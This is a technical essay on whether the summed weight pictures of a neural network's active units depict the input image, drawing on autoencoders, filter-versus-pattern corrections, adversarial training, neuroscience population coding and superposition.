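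A tied weight is used both to detect a feature and to redraw the input, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight has two terms. The first corrects the weight as a detector and is the only term that a classifier's first layer has. The second is unit k's activation multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the drawn pixel's total input. With the usual loss for binary pixels, that slope is the drawn value minus the true one, so the second term corrects the weight much as contrastive divergence does.

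Larochelle also notes that a hidden layer smaller than the input compresses well only images like those in its training set, and that its features are bad for other kinds of input. A layer of 50 features for 256 pixels, trained only on 2s, compresses 2s well but not other kinds of images.

Many autoencoders use separate weights for the encoder and decoder. The pictures that make up the reconstruction then come from the decoder's weights. Training does not require the encoder's input weights to look like anything recognizable, as long as the decoder can reconstruct the image from the activations they produce.

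### Parts and prototypes

Adding the pictures of the active units works best when each picture shows a part of the image, so that the parts add up to the whole. The University of Toronto slide about rebuilding any 2 from a subset of features shows an example. Each of the network's 100 units connects to every pixel, but most learn something local. A prototype instead shows a whole image, so adding three prototypes of an 8 gives at best a thick 8, and adding prototypes of a 3 and a 5 gives the two digits on top of each other.

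*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, January 2026) describes a single layer of 64 ReLU units trained on MNIST with no labels and no decoder. The units' weight pictures look like whole digits, and the paper also measures how well they add up to the input image. A lower output means a better match, and zero is the best match possible. The training objective has three terms. The first rewards the layer when at least one unit has a low output for each image. The second penalises units whose output hardly varies, and the third penalises units whose outputs rise and fall together. With the first term alone, all 64 units stopped varying. Adding the second kept them varying but left them nearly identical, and adding the third reduced the measure of redundancy from 1,875 to 29.

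For comparison, Oursland trained a standard sparse autoencoder, also with 64 hidden units. It had a separate decoder, and its loss combined reconstruction error with a penalty on activity. Each result is an average over five training runs.

| | Layer without a decoder | Standard sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Units with non-zero output per image | 17.2 of 64 | 32.2 of 64 |
| Digits that a simple classifier names correctly from the activations | 93.4% | 90.3% |
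| Mean squared error of the reconstruction | 0.143 | 0.026 |
| Numbers adjusted in training | 50,240 | 101,200 |

Drawn as images, the weights of the 64 units trained without a decoder look like round 0s, slanted 1s, loopy 2s and other digits, each a digit-shaped region of one sign surrounded by the opposite sign. But the sparse autoencoder's encoder weights mostly look like faint noise, with traces of digits in a few units. Oursland argues that the structure is in the decoder, since the encoder only has to produce activations that the decoder can invert.

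The layer with digit-like weights had more than five times the reconstruction error of the sparse autoencoder. It had no decoder, so Oursland drew with its input weights, which gives the activation-weighted sum. The result was probably worse than a completely black picture, which has an error of about 0.11 on MNIST if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. Some of the error may come from brightness, because Oursland did not fit a scale to the sum. There also seems to be a deeper problem, because in this layer a low activation means a match. For an average image, about 47 units are silent and so count as perfect matches, and the sum includes only the 17 that fit worst. The signed sum, which subtracts the weights of silent units, might suit this layer better, but Oursland did not test it. It is also odd to describe the units as prototypes when a typical digit perfectly matches almost three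 quarters of them.

The sparse autoencoder is the more important case for reading weights as perception. It redraws digits fairly accurately, yet its input weights depict almost nothing, so a network can retain an image well without its input weights looking like pieces of it. However, Oursland judged the pictures by eye and scaled each network's colours to its own largest weight, so a few large weights could make the rest look faint. He did not tune the sparse autoencoder, try one with shared weights, or include an untrained layer as a control. Faint structure in single units might also become clearer when 32 of them are added together, but he did not draw that sum.

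### Redrawing an image until it stops changing

Kupeev and Nitzany (2024), in *Semiotics Networks Representing Perceptual Inference*, define a "perceived" image in another way. They pass an image through an autoencoder, feed the output back in, and continue. If the sequence settles on a final image, they call that the percept image of the original. In symbols, with enc for the encoder and dec for the decoder, a percept image p satisfies

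dec(enc(p)) = p

They call this the "awareness property", although as mathematics it says only that another pass would change nothing.

If each pass through the small T layer replaces the image with its active-weight sum, capped at 1, a damaged T becomes a whole T after one pass and then stays the same. The whole T is therefore the damaged T's percept image, and the diagonal's percept image is a blank image.

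In one experiment, Kupeev and Nitzany trained one autoencoder on the 30,508 odd digits in the MNIST training set and another on the 29,492 even ones. Each had six hidden layers and reduced the image to two numbers in the middle. In their illustration for the even digits, the image becomes clearer with each pass. About 6% of random starting points had no percept because they ended in a repeating cycle of images.

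Their even-digit network and Hinton's network for 2s can draw only what they learned from a few kinds of digit, so they tend to redraw an unfamiliar image as a familiar one. Hinton's network reconstructs an image in one pass, as a squashed sum of weights that can be displayed one by one. A percept image may take many passes, each through several layers, and can't be broken down this way. An RBM wouldn't generally have percept images in this strict sense, because its random updates keep moving from one probable image to another.

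Kupeev and Nitzany also put such an autoencoder in front of an ordinary digit classifier. They trained it on only 5 to 50 examples per digit, few enough to memorise, so a new image usually ended up as one of the memorised examples. The classifier received only this final image, or "percept", so in this design the rest of the network does use the perceived picture. A second version, which added random distortions along the way and averaged 500 final images, classified more test digits correctly than the classifier alone when training examples were scarce. They caution that a percept need not be correct, and the percepts in their printed examples do not match the digits the network received.

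## Classifier weights detect patterns without depicting them

A classifier's first layer, like the encoder of Oursland's sparse autoencoder, only has to produce activations that later layers can use. This casts doubt on the first premise, that when a unit fires, the image contains what the unit's weights depict. The premise can fail even for a unit that detects its target perfectly, as an example with a two-pixel image shows.

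### A perfect detector with a misleading picture

Suppose an image has two pixels, A and B, whose values are deviations from average brightness and can therefore be negative. Pixel A contains a signal s plus noise d, and pixel B contains the same noise alone:

A = s + d

B = d

Signal and noise are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For example, the signal could be a small lamp that shines only on A, and the noise a flickering ceiling light that affects both pixels equally. A unit with weights (1, −1) computes A − B, which is exactly the signal s. A unit with weights (1, 0) uses only A and does much worse. If signal and noise are both Gaussian, A has the opposite sign to the signal in a quarter of all images.

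Drawn as an image, the better weights show a bright A beside a dark B, but B contains no signal. With s = 1 and d = 2, the pixels are (3, 2). The unit fires, and its weights add a dark patch at B to the active-weight sum, although B is well above its average. Over all the images that fire the unit, B is bright as often as it is dark. The negative weight on B cancels the noise in A, but the drawing would look the same if darkness at B were part of the signal.

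In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe one measurement channel that contains a brain signal and a heartbeat, and another that contains only the heartbeat. They conclude that non-zero weights on both channels show only that the signal is in at least one of them. They warn against using such weights to decide where a surgeon should cut.

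The misleading weight can also be positive and larger than the weight on the signal. In the second example, the first channel averages 1.5 in one experimental condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second channel averages 0 in both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, even though the second contains no information about the condition. Including the second channel raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

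*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses the two-pixel case to make the stronger point that the noise largely determines the direction of the weights. If the noise in B is half as strong as in A, the weights that cancel it are (1, −2), so fainter noise produces a larger weight. If the signal moves from A to B, the best weights are (−1, 1), which reverses the colours in the original picture of the weights. Someone who saw only the weights could not tell which pixel contained the signal.

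### From weights to pattern

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, and distinguish them from the pattern, which shows how the image changes as the unit's response changes. They also give a formula that converts one into the other. Write y = w·x for the unit's response before the threshold and Σ for the covariance matrix of the pixels, a table of how every pair of pixels varies together. The pattern is

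a = Σw / Var(y)

In the two-pixel case, A has a variance of 2 (1 from the signal and 1 from the noise), B has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 for A and 1 − 1 = 0 for B. The response is s, which has a variance of 1, so dividing by that variance leaves the pattern at (1, 0), without the false dark patch at B.

The formula works because each entry of Σw is the covariance between one pixel and the response. Dividing this covariance by the variance of the response gives the slope of the line that best predicts the pixel from the response. The pattern therefore shows how much each pixel rises, on average, when the response rises by 1.

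The difference matters for the sums. Give the layer a second unit, with weights (0, 1), which responds to the noise. Its pattern is (1, 1), because the noise brightens both pixels. For the image (3, 2), the two units have activations of 1 and 2. The activation-weighted sum is 1 × (1, −1) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 1), which is wrong at both pixels. The same sum with patterns in place of weights is 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 2), which is the image. The activations contained everything needed to rebuild it, but the weights were the wrong pictures to add. (The result is exact because there are as many units as pixels, both units fire and their responses are uncorrelated. For correlated responses, the formula needs the covariance matrix of all the responses, which amounts to decoding the units jointly.)

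Weights and patterns are guaranteed to match, up to a scale factor, only if the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) states this condition in terms of the covariance matrix. The four-unit layer that produced a T meets it if all 512 black-and-white images are equally likely. In that case, each unit's weights accurately show the pattern that goes with its response. Real images are far from meeting this condition because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness.

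The 2026 paper also applies the distinction to sparse autoencoders, in which the encoder acts as a filter and the decoder as a pattern. This fits Oursland's finding of noise-like encoder weights.

Patterns are also limited, because they show whatever accompanies a unit's response in a particular collection of images, whether or not the unit uses it. Suppose half of all images are the letter T on nine pixels and half are blank. The top-row unit's response is 1.5 for every T and −1.5 for every blank image. All five inked pixels change by 1 when the response changes by 3, so the unit's pattern is a complete, faint T, including the stem, to which the unit has no connection.

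*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) shows that Haufe's pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions they produce. Two detectors with very different weights but the same responses therefore have the same pattern. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know how a unit computes its response, but an advantage for someone who wants to know what its firing indicates about the image. For example, suppose we added a small cross to every unit's weights in a corner that is blank in all MNIST images. No response to any of these digits would change, but the cross would appear in every active-weight sum with at least one firing unit. It would not appear in any pattern, because pixels that never vary have no covariance with anything.

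### Averaging the images that fire a unit

One can also find a pattern without using the weights, by averaging the images that activate a unit and subtracting the average of the images that don't.

For Gaussian images, this gives the same direction as Haufe's formula. Measure pixels from their averages, as before. Among Gaussian images with the same response y, the average image is a times y, because the best prediction of each pixel from the response is a straight line and a contains the slopes. Averaging over all images that fire the unit therefore gives a times the average response of those images, and the same holds for the silent ones. So

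(average firing image) − (average silent image) = a × (average y when firing − average y when silent)

The number in the last brackets is always positive, so the difference points along a, whatever the unit's bias. In the two-pixel case with no bias, the average response is about 0.80 for firing images and −0.80 for silent ones. The two average images are (0.80, 0) and (−0.80, 0), and their difference is (1.60, 0), which is zero at B.

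The difference of averages has an exact meaning for any images, even digit images, which are far from Gaussian because most of their pixels are close to pure black or pure white. If the response is the unit's entry in the binary code, 1 or 0, then each pixel's covariance with the response, divided by the response's variance, equals the difference of the two averages at that pixel. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) uses this result for human-labelled concepts, which an image either has or lacks. The difference of averages is therefore the pattern for the binary code, just as Haufe's formula gives the pattern for the graded total.

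In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (September 2026), Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla picture the hidden units of a digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLU units, and ten outputs. Much of the paper uses polynomial equations to describe which binary codes occur for each digit. To picture a unit, they average the training images that activate it, average those that don't, and call the difference a "feature balance map". The method also works for the second hidden layer, whose weights can't be drawn directly as images.

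Yerrapati and colleagues describe the red and blue regions of a map as contributing positively or negatively to the unit's activation. This reverses the usual mistake by treating differences of averages, which show what accompanies a response, as if they were weights, which show what contributes to it. In the two-pixel case, the balance map is blank at B, although B contributes to the unit's every response.

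The paper also shows balance maps for whole digit classes, as evidence of structure that the hidden layers learned. But if the network names nearly all digits correctly, the map for "3" must be nearly the same as the average 3 minus the average of all other digits, which can be computed from the labels without a network. The maps for hidden units are more informative, because the labels don't determine which images activate a hidden unit. The paper doesn't add up the maps of the units that a single image activates, so it doesn't test whether a code can be turned back into a picture.

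Averaging the images that activate a unit can also reveal that the unit has no single pattern. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) studied VGG-M, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 of the image crops that activated it most, weighting each crop by its activation. The averages for many first-layer units showed oriented edges, and those for some deeper units showed recognisable dog faces or cars. Other averages showed only a blur, which was directly related to how much the crops differed. For those units, even a correctly computed average does not show what is in any particular image that activates them.

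### PatternNet and its successors

Kindermans and colleagues extended Haufe's correction to deep classifiers, but first had to establish whether it was needed there. If noise has no structure, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the smallest weights that recover the signal point in the same direction as the signal, so they depict it well. The weights are misleading only when the noise is correlated across inputs.

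They tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three further layers, using ImageNet photographs. For each unit, they took a candidate direction for the signal, subtracted the part of each input attributed to it, and fitted the best linear readout of the unit's response from the remainder. If the direction captures the signal, this readout should predict the response poorly. The candidates were the unit's own weights, Haufe's pattern, a new version of that pattern for ReLU units, and a random direction as a baseline. They measured the results on 50,000 photographs not used to fit the patterns or the readouts.

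In the first layer, the weights removed some of the information, so Kindermans and colleagues conclude that weights and patterns are similar there. In higher layers, the weights did not do much better than random directions. The fitted patterns did far better in every layer. The first-layer result is encouraging for the active-weight sum, because that is the layer whose weights one can draw and add. But a first-layer unit in VGG-16 covers only 3 by 3 pixels, so it can do little of the noise-cancelling that a unit connected to all 784 pixels of a digit can do.

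Because of its threshold, a ReLU unit's weights need to cancel noise only in the images that fire it, so Kindermans and colleagues fit one pattern to those images and another to the images that leave the unit silent. PatternNet, their method for drawing what a network detects, works like a gradient calculation but replaces each unit's weights with its firing pattern on the way back to the pixels. Applied to a single layer, starting from the activations, it gives the sum of the units' firing patterns, each multiplied by its unit's activation. It treats units one at a time, so content that two units share still counts twice.

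A second experiment supports the separate patterns, but not Haufe's simpler correction with a single pattern. The experimenters cut each photograph into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced each patch with its average colour, starting with those that a method rated most important. The faster the network's confidence in its answer fell, the better the rating. Ratings based on the firing patterns did best by a large margin. Those based on Haufe's pattern did worse than those based on the plain weights and beat only a random order. The choice of images used to calculate a pattern evidently matters for a thresholded unit.

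Later work has mostly applied the distinction to labelled concepts, not to drawing the units of a layer. *Navigating Neural Space* uses patterns instead of classifier weights to find the direction in a hidden layer that represents a concept. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the approach beyond linear models, aiming to assign no importance to inputs that, like pixel B, only help to cancel noise. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* finds that removing the pattern direction from a network's activations erases the linear information about a concept, while removing the filter direction blocks only one particular detector. Haufe's correction is now routine in brain research. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a 2026 study, applies it with standard software because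 uncorrected decoders put weight on sources with no relevant signal.

### What the weights of digit classifiers look like

In theory, weights can mislead, but the theory doesn't establish how badly they do so in an ordinary classifier. The available drawings range widely, from ml4a's pseudo-digits to the nearly random weights in 3Blue1Brown's classifier. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, draws the weights of 16 of a classifier's 40 hidden units after only eight passes through the training images. The network classifies 95.3% of new digits correctly. According to the documentation, longer training would give much smoother pictures, and weights without structure may belong to units that the network doesn't use.

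*Over Parameterized Two-level Neural Networks Can Learn Near Optimal Feature Representations* (2019) shows trained MNIST weights next to random ones. In the trained weights, edges and digit-like structure appear in the centre. The corners still look like their random starting values, as expected from the learning rule, because those pixels are always blank.

Those leftover corner weights partly cancel in the sum if they are independent random numbers. If 30 units fire, the speckle is about 5.5 times (the square root of 30) as strong as in a single picture, while anything that all 30 pictures share is 30 times as strong. The sum can therefore look cleaner than the individual pictures. However, content that most units share will appear for most images, so a clean sum may contain little information about the image that produced the code.

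The look of the weights also depends on the loss, even if accuracy stays the same. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, compared two digit classifiers without hidden layers, both about 92.5% accurate. The first used the standard loss with softmax, in which a label's score is the dot product w·x. The second used the distance between the image and the weights:

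d = |w − x|

The probability of a label is proportional to 1/dⁿ, where d is the distance between the image and the label's weights and n is a fixed exponent. A probability of 1 requires a distance of zero, so training pulls each label's weights towards the images with that label. With dot products, the score must grow without limit to reach a probability of 1, and nothing pulls the weights towards an image. The distance-based weights looked like typical digits, unlike the standard ones. Two networks can therefore classify digits equally well while only one has weights that depict them, because its formula compares the weights with the image directly.

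In networks that connect every unit to the whole image, weights are even harder to read when the images are photographs. ml4a also trained a network without hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The weights had far less definition than those for digits, although the pictures for ships and airplanes were mostly blue around the edges, where sea and sky tend to be. Convolutional networks have more readable weights, at least in the first layer. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) cites AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, whose 96 first-layer filters are readable because each covers 11 by 11 pixels in full colour. For most networks, it calls drawings of weights "not very informative".

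### Sums in trained classifiers

Published pictures of the exact sum of the active units' weights in an ordinary trained classifier are very hard to find, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how closely that sum resembles the input image. The clear demonstrations come from Hinton's restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs).

The closest published example from a classifier is in Arora, Liang and Ma's *Why are deep nets reversible* (2015). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units each to label CIFAR-10 photographs, then ran it backwards from the upper hidden layer. At each layer, they computed the activation-weighted sum, set negative values to zero and erased some of the remaining values at random. They show the results for a few photographs and describe them as noisy versions of the originals.

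This gives some support to the idea that a classifier's own weights can redraw its input, but it is weak evidence that the exact sum can. The procedure uses graded activations, passes through two layers and deliberately adds noise. Arora and colleagues report no pixel error. They prove that, under certain conditions, feeding the drawn image back into the network gives roughly the activations it came from. They say they do not try to reconstruct the original image, since many images share the same activations. Their proof holds even for random weights, so it can't show that a unit's weights depict what the unit learned to detect.

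Some classifiers are also trained to reconstruct their input. *Boosting Mapping Functionality of Neural Networks via Latent Feature Generation* (2019) sends a classifier's activations back through the same weights and trains the network to make the result resemble the input. If a sum of weights resembles the input in such a network, this extra training is probably the reason, as it is in an autoencoder with shared weights.

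### Does adversarial training improve the picture?

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training defends against such attacks by finding a damaging alteration for each training image and training on the altered version. It also unexpectedly makes pictures of the network's gradients easier to recognise.

Part of the reason is geometric. A linear classifier that separates two labels by the sign of w·x has a flat boundary. An image's distance from that boundary is |x||cos θ|, where θ is again the angle between the image and the weights. For images of a given length, a larger distance therefore requires weights that point more nearly along the image or directly away from it. The survey *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) cites a proof of this link between robustness and alignment. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights,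 so here the result applies to the weight picture itself.

The two-pixel example shows what the improvement costs. Let the signal be either +1 or −1, with Gaussian noise as before, and let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.6. The noise-cancelling weights (1, −1) are always right on untouched images, but the attacker can shift their response by 1.2, enough to reverse every answer. Weights of (1, 0) limit the shift to 0.6. They are right on 84% of untouched images and about 66% of attacked ones, and no other weights do better against this attack. (If the attacker can change each pixel by less than 0.5, cancelling the noise is still the best choice.)

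The robust weights depict the signal correctly, but only because the unit now computes s + d instead of s, and it makes more mistakes on normal images. The weights also differ from the pattern of the unit's own response, which is (1, 0.5) by Haufe's formula because the noise at B now rises and falls with the response. In this example, the function had to change for the picture to improve, so better depiction and a different function are not rival explanations.

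Studies of larger networks suggest the same, though most examine gradients through many layers rather than first-layer weights. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) argue that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the directions in which realistic images vary. They also found a trade-off between test accuracy and gradient interpretability, as in the two-pixel case. The survey reports that robust networks rely less on texture and more on shape, and *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) finds that adversarial training concentrates a model on fewer features.

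*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that the first layer of its robust convolutional network for digits "degrades into a few thresholding filters", with only three nonzero filters. A thresholding filter passes on a pixel's value if it is large enough and otherwise outputs zero, which removes small alterations. If such a filter reads a single pixel at each position, adding its weights wherever it fires would give a nearly perfect black-and-white copy of the digit. The copy would make the layer seem to perceive the digit well, even though it had detected no strokes.

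*Feature Purification* (2020) makes the best case that adversarial training helps weights depict features. It proposes that ordinary training leaves small mixtures of many other features in each unit's weights, and that adversarial training removes them while keeping the main feature. Its experiments also find this purification in deep layers. Even under this theory, the unit's responses change, because the mixtures made the network easy to fool. A network with its lower layers fixed at robust weights and only its upper layers trained in the ordinary way still had 0% accuracy under attack.

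Recent results confirm the side effect and show how limited it is. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026) studies attacks that use a classifier's gradients to recover what its training images looked like. Across its test networks, greater robustness generally went with more recognisable gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (November 2026) uses a robust classifier to steer an image generator, because the gradients of standard classifiers are too unconstrained. Softmax probabilities stay the same when the same quantity is added to every label's score, so if that quantity varies with the image, it can give the scores' gradients almost any appearance.

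*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) replaces judgements by eye with a measurement. It compares the main directions of variation among the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class with those among natural images. The agreement was no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. A gradient can therefore look convincingly like a dog while the network still classifies as dogs a vast range of inputs that look nothing like them.

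## Units that overlap, share meanings or stay silent

The second premise behind reading the sum as perception is that the pictures formed by the units' weights add up to the image. This could fail even if every unit's weights depicted exactly what the unit detects. It already failed slightly for the T on nine pixels, where the active-weight sum counted the top-centre pixel twice.

### Correcting the double count

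Two units overlap when the dot product of their weights is not zero. The top-row and middle-column units each have weights of 1 on three pixels and share one of those pixels, so their dot product is 1. The dot product of each with itself is 3.

The least-squares method multiplies each picture by a coefficient and chooses the coefficients, c₁ and c₂, that minimise the squared error, which is the squared difference from the T added up over all pixels. At the best choice, whatever is left of the T after subtracting the reconstruction has a dot product of zero with both pictures. (If it didn't, using slightly more or less of one picture would reduce the error.) This gives two equations:

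3c₁ + c₂ = 3

c₁ + 3c₂ = 3

The 3 on the right of each equation is the dot product of that unit's weights with the T. Both coefficients are 3/4. The top-centre pixel drops from 2 to 1.5, the other inked pixels drop from 1 to 0.75, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. The error can't fall further, because no mixture of these two pictures dims the shared pixel without dimming the rest.

For any number of firing units, let G be the table of dot products between their weights, with wⱼ·wₖ in row j and column k, and let r be the list of their dot products with the image. The best coefficients are

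c = G⁻¹r

and the reconstruction is c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … over the firing units. If no two units overlap and all weights have length 1, G⁻¹ changes nothing and the dot products themselves are the right coefficients. (If one unit's weights are a mixture of the others', G has no inverse, and a standard substitute called the pseudoinverse does the same job.)

The correction requires the dot products in r, which the binary code does not contain. Anyone who knows the biases can recover them from the graded code, because a firing ReLU unit's activation minus its bias is its dot product with the image. For the T without its top-right pixel, r is (2, 3) and the coefficients are 3/8 and 7/8. The squared error falls from 2 to 0.625. The missing corner, which the active-weight sum restored at full brightness, now appears at 0.375, but so does the top-left corner, which had ink in the image.

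### The same sum in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced this problem when they tried to infer the direction of a movement from the firing of nerve cells. In *Neuronal population coding of movement direction*, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) studied cells in the primate motor cortex that each respond to a broad range of arm movements. They used an activation-weighted sum, with arrows in place of pictures. They gave each cell an arrow along its preferred direction, scaled it by the change in the cell's activity, and added the arrows. The total, called the population vector, pointed in the direction of the movement.

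Dayan and Abbott's textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* explains when the sum works. At low wind speeds, a cricket senses wind direction with four nerve cells, whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each cell fires in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the wind and its preferred direction, and stays silent if the cosine is negative. At most two cells fire at once, and their preferred directions are perpendicular, so adding those directions, each weighted by its cell's firing rate, recovers the wind direction. In simulations with realistic variability in the firing, the error was about 6 degrees.

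The preferred directions of cells in the motor cortex overlap, but they are spread roughly evenly, so their sum, weighted by the cells' responses, still points the right way on average. For example, any two of three unit arrows 120 degrees apart overlap, with a dot product of −1/2, but if responses can be negative, the weighted sum is always exactly 1.5 times the true arrow. (Many motor cells can signal a negative value by firing below their resting rate.) Evenly spread overlap affects only the length of the sum, which for an image would be its contrast.

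Uneven overlap also changes the direction. Suppose three cells prefer 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and the arm moves at 0 degrees. Their responses are 1, 0.71 and 0, and the arrows add up to a movement at 18 degrees, pulled towards the crowded side. The optimal linear estimator, a method from 1994, corrects this. *Decoding arm speed during reaching* describes it as a modified population vector that treats decoding as ordinary regression:

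d = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀr

The rows of B are the preferred directions, Bᵀ is B with rows and columns swapped, and r lists the firing rates. Bᵀr is the plain population vector, and the inverse removes the effect of the uneven spread. In the example, the corrected estimate is exactly 0 degrees. *The influence of non-stationarity of spike signals on decoding performance* points out that the two methods perform equally well if BᵀB is the identity matrix. The inverse here has one row per coordinate of the direction, whereas G has one row per firing unit. This is because a direction has fewer coordinates than there are cells, while an image usually has more pixels than firing units. Both formulas are forms of the pseudoinverse.

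The plain sum remains useful in practice. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, a 2025 review, describes a study of finger and wrist movements in which 132 of 176 motor cells had a preferred direction and the population vector closely matched the actual movement. But in *Population coding in mouse visual cortex*, the plain sum did worst among the decoding methods tested. The cells' preferred directions were unevenly distributed, and most cells responded to motion in two opposite directions. One arrow can't represent such a cell, and arrows for its two directions cancel when added.

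### Competition between units

A network can also remove the double counting before the pictures are added, if each unit subtracts its contribution from the image after responding, so that the next unit responds only to what is left. For the T, a unit's coefficient is the dot product of its picture with the remaining image, divided by 3, and its contribution is its picture times that coefficient. The top-row unit responds first, with a coefficient of 1, and removes the whole top row. Only two of the middle column's three pixels remain, so the middle-column unit gets a coefficient of 0.667. Subtracting its contribution makes the shared pixel negative, which lowers the top-row unit's total on the second pass. The total coefficients for the top-row and middle-column units are 0.778 and 0.741 after two passes and 0.753 and 0.749 after three, approaching the 3/4 that least squares gives for each.

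Hesselroth and Schulten built a model of the visual system on this principle in *The Dynamics of Image Processing by Feature Maps in the Primary Visual Cortex* (2005). Its units detect edges at various orientations and overlap considerably. Connections run from a relay station to these units, and inhibitory connections with the same weights run back to subtract each unit's contribution from the relay's image. Hesselroth and Schulten show that summing each unit's responses over many passes gives the least-squares coefficients, so no other weighting of the same pictures has a lower squared error.

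Hesselroth and Schulten tested the model on images filtered by a model retina, which keeps edges and removes broad areas of even brightness. The reconstruction of a portrait began to resemble the filtered input after one pass and came close to it after twenty. Without feedback, it was slightly worse than after one pass with feedback. In a simple pattern of black and white rectangles, the shapes of individual units' weights were visible after one pass, but after twenty the units combined to form smooth edges, even in places where no single unit had an edge. Hesselroth and Schulten judged these results by eye. They doubt that the brain redraws images this way, and use the reconstruction only to show that the units' activity contains the information.

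Sparse coding adds a cost for activity, so that few units take part. It chooses coefficients of zero or more that minimise

|x − (c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ)|² + λ(c₁ + … + cₘ)

where λ sets the cost. Without the cost, the best coefficients for the T would use all four units, with 0.733 for the two that fire and 0.067 for each of the other two. With λ = 1, the coefficients are 0.625, 0.625, 0 and 0. The left-column unit now stays silent because the other units account for most of the one inked pixel it covers.

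In sparse coding, the activation-weighted sum is the network's own reconstruction and needs no correction for overlap. But in the first layer of an ordinary classifier, each unit responds to the whole image regardless of what the other units have detected.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Another problem is that some units are polysemantic, meaning that they detect several things. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) cites a unit in CLIP, a network trained on images and text, that responds both to pictures of spiders and to the written name "Spider-Man".

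Suppose the top-row unit in the small T layer also has weights of 1 on the bottom row, so that either row makes it fire. It still fires correctly for a T, but the active-weight sum is now (1, 2, 1; 0, 1, 0; 1, 2, 1). With values capped at 1, this is a capital I. The least-squares correction dims both the false bottom corners and the true top corners to 0.43, because a single coefficient controls both rows. Telling a T from an I requires information from another unit.

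Polysemantic units are one sign of superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has units. A feature here is a property of the input, and its direction is the list of activations it produces across the layer. A layer of 100 units can have only 100 mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. But a polysemantic unit doesn't prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe two features that each have their own unit. Rotating the features' directions by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original activations exactly.

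### What overlap adds to the sum

The unwanted terms follow from the definition of the activation-weighted sum. Suppose all weights have length 1, and the image is a sum of the units' own pictures with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on. Unit k's dot product with the image is then

wₖ·x = fₖ + (the sum of fⱼ(wₖ·wⱼ) over all other features j)

The first term is the signal. The rest is cross-talk, in which other features drive the unit through overlapping weights. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, and the units have no biases or thresholds, the activation-weighted sum is

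w₁ + (w₂·w₁)w₂ + (w₃·w₁)w₃ + …

Everything after w₁ is unwanted. Each overlapping unit adds its own picture in proportion to its overlap with the feature that is actually there.

A threshold can remove weak cross-talk. If a unit's overlap with the feature is 0.3 and its bias is −0.4, the unit stays silent. If its bias is −0.2, its activation is 0.1 and it adds a faint picture to the activation-weighted sum. The active-weight sum adds that picture at full strength, so cross-talk that barely activates a unit counts as much as a true detection. Making every bias more negative removes more cross-talk, but it also weakens true detections and causes units to miss faint features.

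Shi and colleagues show that features can survive this interference even when a sum can't show them. In their smallest example, a single unit without a ReLU stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads positive values as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2 is wrong only when both are present. If each feature independently appears in 5% of images, both appear in 0.25% of images, and the decoder accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder accounts for 50%, however rare the features are. The activation-weighted sum is a linear decoder, since it multiplies activations by fixed pictures and adds the results, so a poor sum is weak evidence that a layer has lost features.

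Some lost information can't be recovered by any decoder. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, a decoder with a ReLU recovers it exactly, because all the cross-talk is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When all three are equally strong, their directions cancel, and the activations are the same as for an input with no features.

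The number of features present at once matters more than the total number stored. According to results collected by Shi and colleagues, the number of units a single linear decoder needs to read every combination of k active features grows almost as fast as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations can work with a number roughly proportional to k log(d/k), where d is the total number of features. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the units needed in the first case but only about doubles them in the second. The second result depends on the features' directions having suitable mathematical properties, and the decoder must be given those directions, which researchers usually don't know for a trained network.

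### Features as sets of units

A feature may also belong to a set of units rather than to a single unit. Adler and colleagues found such sets in small networks they trained on logical formulas. The network in their main example has 16 inputs, each 0 or 1, and 16 hidden ReLU units. It has to output "true" if both inputs are 1 in at least one of eight fixed pairs.

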